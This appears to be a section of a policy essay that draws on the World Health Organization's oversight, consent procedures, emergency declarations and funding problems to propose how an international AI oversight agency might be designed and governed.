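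The budget committee reviews the budget, the audits and the evaluations, but under its terms of reference it can only make recommendations to the Executive Board. The Assembly has stronger sanctions because it approves the budget and elects the Director-General, but cutting the budget mostly hurts the programmes, and the election normally happens once every five years.

Oversight of the WHO's emergency work is the best test of accountability, because the overseers did their job. In 2016 the WHO set up an independent committee to monitor its emergencies programme. The committee visits countries and publishes its findings, and since 2018 it has reported to the Assembly through the Director-General, according to the WHO.

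The committee's 2026 report criticised some of the Director-General's choices. The committee had wanted the head of the emergencies programme to rank as a deputy Director-General and to be chosen by competition. The job now ranks lower and the Director-General fills it directly, which the committee called a "substantial erosion" of its authority. It also worried that regional directors were gaining control over emergency staff and budgets. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, reported that member states gave these warnings little attention and were more interested in the shortage of emergency money. According to the WHO's summary of the meeting, delegates "noted" the report.

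An AI agency could fix this easily. Its overseers should report directly to the member states, and its head should have to accept or reject each recommendation in writing within, say, 90 days. Members would vote on any rejection, but only on matters of how the agency is run. If they could also vote on whether a company's model was dangerous, the company's home government would lobby them, as governments did over the WHO's limit on sugar.

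The WHO had no formal procedure for investigating its Director-General until May 2025, and agreeing on one took six years. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* describes the procedure's weak points. An internal office that works under the Director-General must find that a complaint deserves attention before outside investigators can look at it. The Executive Board can then stop the case before a full investigation, and the Board's officers decide whether to start disciplinary proceedings.

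Several groups of governments insisted on keeping this control, with some reason, since an agency's head should answer to its members. In an AI agency, though, governments could protect a head who had favoured their companies, or pursue one who had criticised them. An outside body should therefore decide whether to investigate, and the members should decide only the penalty and give their reasons publicly.

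### Opt-out or ratification

The 2024 health amendments and the pandemic agreement make a fairly good natural comparison of two ways to get states' consent. The amendments bind every state that doesn't object in time, and they took effect less than 16 months after the Assembly adopted them. Ramakrishnan counts 11 rejections and 2 reservations, so the amendments cover about 94% of the 197 states in the system. The pandemic agreement binds only states that ratify it, and 18 months after its adoption no state can sign it yet. The unfinished annex explains most of that delay, but getting the 60 ratifications the agreement needs to take effect would take a long time anyway.

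Ratification gives much better evidence of consent than silence does, because it takes a deliberate decision and often a vote in parliament.

Wide coverage may justify weaker consent for health rules, but the number of states covered is a misleading measure for AI. The United States, which rejected the health amendments, has 75% of the computing power in the UN AI Panel's figures, so a rule that bound every other country would cover at most 25% of it. An opt-out rule is good at bringing in inattentive governments, but those that matter most for AI will be watching closely.

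Ratification would make sense for the founding treaty and for any new power over states or companies. Members could use the opt-out rule for technical updates, such as new methods of testing models, because waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify them would leave the agency using old tests. Any parliament that wanted a vote could get one extension of the opt-out deadline. The drawback is that two versions of the technical rules would sometimes be in force at once, as with the Regulations now.

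Founders might also have the treaty take effect only once the ratifying states hold a certain share of the world's computing power. This would stop the agency from starting work without the countries it most needs to inspect. But on the Panel's figures, any threshold above 25% would let the United States prevent the agency from opening.

### A clause that limits powers

The pandemic agreement explicitly states that the WHO can't order lockdowns or change a country's laws. An agency without such powers loses almost nothing by including a clause like this, and can use it to answer honest critics clearly. The clause also guides courts and future staff if someone later tries to read broader powers into the text.

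An AI agency with inspectors couldn't promise never to give orders, so its treaty would have to list what inspectors may do and leave everything else to governments. For example, the treaty might let inspectors examine data centres above a stated size and run tests on a model, but forbid them to copy the model.

A list can miss things. If the treaty covered only the training of new models, the agency couldn't examine an existing one that a company had altered to make it more dangerous until members amended the treaty, which could take years. Founders who choose a list accept some gaps in return for consent, which seems right for powers this intrusive.

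### Early drafts and fixed notice

Legislators and the public couldn't read the final health amendments before the Assembly adopted them. Publishing a full draft after every round of talks would have let them object while changes were still possible.

Publishing drafts could slow the talks, because diplomats find it harder to drop a position they have defended in public. Companies would also read the drafts as closely as anyone else. But well-connected companies often hear about drafts anyway, while a member of parliament from a small country may not. Publishing the text without saying which government proposed each phrase would leave diplomats some room to compromise.

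A notice period only helps if it covers the text that members will vote on, and the WHO's four-month rule didn't clearly do so. An AI agency could bar changes to the final text for 60 days before any vote, except corrections to spelling and translation. The health amendments took about 44 months from the first proposals to taking effect, so two more months would have added less than 5%.

If members vote once a year and proposals need 60 days' notice, the main danger is that a compromise reached 50 days before the meeting would have to wait until the next one. The agency should be able to call a special session as soon as the 60 days are up. In an emergency, members could adopt a temporary rule without notice, which would expire after six months unless they confirmed it.

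### Who may declare an emergency?

In May 2026 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before the expert committee had met. He declared the Ebola emergency after consulting the health ministers of both affected countries. According to WHO (2026), the committee met two days later and agreed with him.

Critics dislike leaving such declarations to one official, and Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) partly supports them. During COVID-19, governments cited the WHO's declaration in decrees and used it to justify restrictions, and courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful. So a declaration can have legal effects inside a country even though the Regulations give it none.

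An AI agency could let its head declare an emergency immediately, but end the declaration after a week if a majority of an expert committee voted against it. The table applies this rule to three outbreaks.

| Outbreak | What the Director-General did | The committee's view | Result under the one-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Waited for eight days | Divided at first | An early declaration could have stood |
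| Mpox, July 2022 | Declared an emergency | Mostly against | The emergency would have ended after a week |
| Ebola, May 2026 | Declared before the committee met | In favour | The emergency would have stood |

The rule keeps the speed of a single decision and adds a check soon afterwards. It would sometimes end an emergency declaration that should have continued, and the mpox case may be an example. The experts would also need to have no ties to AI companies, which could otherwise use the committee to remove an inconvenient warning.

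The WHO's duty to consult the affected government first would work badly for AI. The company that caused the problem would often be based in that government's country, and 48 hours of consultation is a long time if criminals are copying a dangerous model. The agency should tell the government what it is about to do, then hear its objections over the following week.

### Would weaker powers be safer?

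Giving an AI agency only the power to advise probably wouldn't spare it a backlash like the WHO's. Critics accused the WHO of planning to order lockdowns even though it couldn't compel any state. The United States voted against the UN AI Panel, which can't even recommend a policy.

Weak powers also make an agency less useful. In 2025 the WHO sent governments 255 requests to verify reports of possible health threats, according to Ramakrishnan. Governments answered 61% within the 24 hours that the Regulations allow, and the other 100 or so requests got a late reply or none. An AI agency with similar powers could ask a government about a suspicious new model but might not get a prompt answer.

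Governments have also found it easy to ignore the WHO's advice. Within days of the Ebola declaration, the United States banned entry to travellers from three African countries on the basis of nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket measures like these may break the Regulations, which require restrictions to be proportionate. Such measures also give countries a reason to hide future outbreaks.

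An agency's powers do affect how much opposition it meets. Most states accepted the health amendments, perhaps because the amendments required so little of them. An agency that could send inspectors into a laboratory would face true objections as well as false ones, and some governments that tolerate a purely advisory one would refuse to join.

The best reply is that open, ratified powers are easier to defend than vague ones. When American officials claimed that the WHO could order lockdowns, its defenders had to explain that an alarming list of measures was only advice. If a treaty states exactly which data centres inspectors may enter, supporters can quote it and critics have to argue about the actual power. Ratification also removes the complaint that silence counts as consent. These objections to vague wording and poor procedure were among the critics' better arguments against the WHO.

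This reply has limits, because campaigners called the pandemic agreement a power grab even though it requires ratification and disclaims any power to give orders. Clear terms also help governments see what they would be giving up. When the talks stalled in 2024, the Heritage Foundation welcomed the delay and said one of the disputes behind it was over the WHO's control of pandemic-related materials, which negotiators were in fact discussing.

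Negotiators usually deal with such objections by softening the text. ASIL Insights (2025) describes many duties in the pandemic agreement as legally binding but "softer and aspirational" in content, and Chatham House doubted that an agreement with so few enforceable commitments could achieve much. The agreement attracted as much hostility as a strong treaty would have, without the benefits of one. An AI agency would do better with two or three firm powers than with thirty soft duties. If the governments that matter won't ratify even those, an advisory body may be all that is possible for now, though its founders shouldn't expect its weakness to protect it from similar hostility.

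### Where the comparison with health fails

Writers on AI governance differ over how much to take from global health governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses the International Health Regulations among several existing models, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for lessons in international security agreements instead. Those agreements are a sensible place to look when designing inspections, since the WHO has no right to inspect a country. The WHO is more useful as evidence about money and public consent, because it has had so much trouble with both.

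A new disease can appear in any country, so the WHO needs nearly all of them to take part. Advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and Curl notes that American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the supply chain for AI hardware. An AI agency therefore has much less reason than the WHO to seek the widest possible coverage, but it has a greater need for real consent, because one country's refusal can remove most of what the agency was meant to monitor.

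Equal votes are also harder to defend because two countries have nearly all advanced AI. Countries with hardly any could outvote them, much as countries that paid little could outvote the United States in the 1980s. Weighting votes by computing power would be worse, since the United States would win every vote. Equal votes seem tolerable if members use them to oversee the agency's conduct, while each state decides for itself whether to ratify new powers for the agency.

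AI companies are also far richer than any agency is likely to be. Even national bodies have small budgets. In 2024, according to Curl, the British government's AI safety institute had about $132 million and the American one had $10 million.

The WHO's experience with sugar and drug companies still applies, because those companies exerted influence mainly through governments, and AI companies can do the same. But rules on gifts, the WHO's main defence against private money, would not stop an AI company from hiring the agency's best inspectors at several times their salary. Nor would they address the company's control over most of the evidence about its own models. The agency would need to bar inspectors for a couple of years from working for companies they had inspected, and pay them enough to accept that restriction. It would also need to run its own tests on the models.

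An AI agency would have to judge its main funders, so it couldn't be as discreet as the WHO. According to Daugirdas, the WHO posts its analysis of alleged violations of the International Health Regulations on a website that the public can't see. An AI agency that did the same would be hard to trust, so it should publish its findings and let companies remove trade secrets but not criticism.

The access that donors now demand from UN agencies would be especially dangerous at an AI agency. A government that could examine the agency's spending might learn which laboratory the inspectors planned to visit next, and warn it. The case for one audit that serves all members is therefore stronger for AI than for health.

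AI also changes faster than governments can write treaties, and it could change a great deal in the 44 months that the health amendments took. This is the most serious objection to long notice periods and ratification.

Health has faced a similar problem, because a new virus also spreads faster than governments can negotiate. The International Health Regulations of 1969 covered a short list of named diseases, so they didn't apply to SARS when it appeared. The 2005 version covers any event that meets general criteria, as Völkerrechtsblog explains, so the WHO could respond to COVID-19 without waiting for members to amend it. An AI treaty could likewise describe dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, instead of naming types of model or setting a threshold for computing power that would soon be out of date.

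General criteria are vaguer than a list, and vagueness was one of the critics' objections to the health amendments. The treaty can limit this problem by defining the agency's powers strictly and keeping only the triggers for them flexible. Inspectors could then examine kinds of AI that nobody foresaw when governments ratified the treaty, but only with the powers it already gave them.
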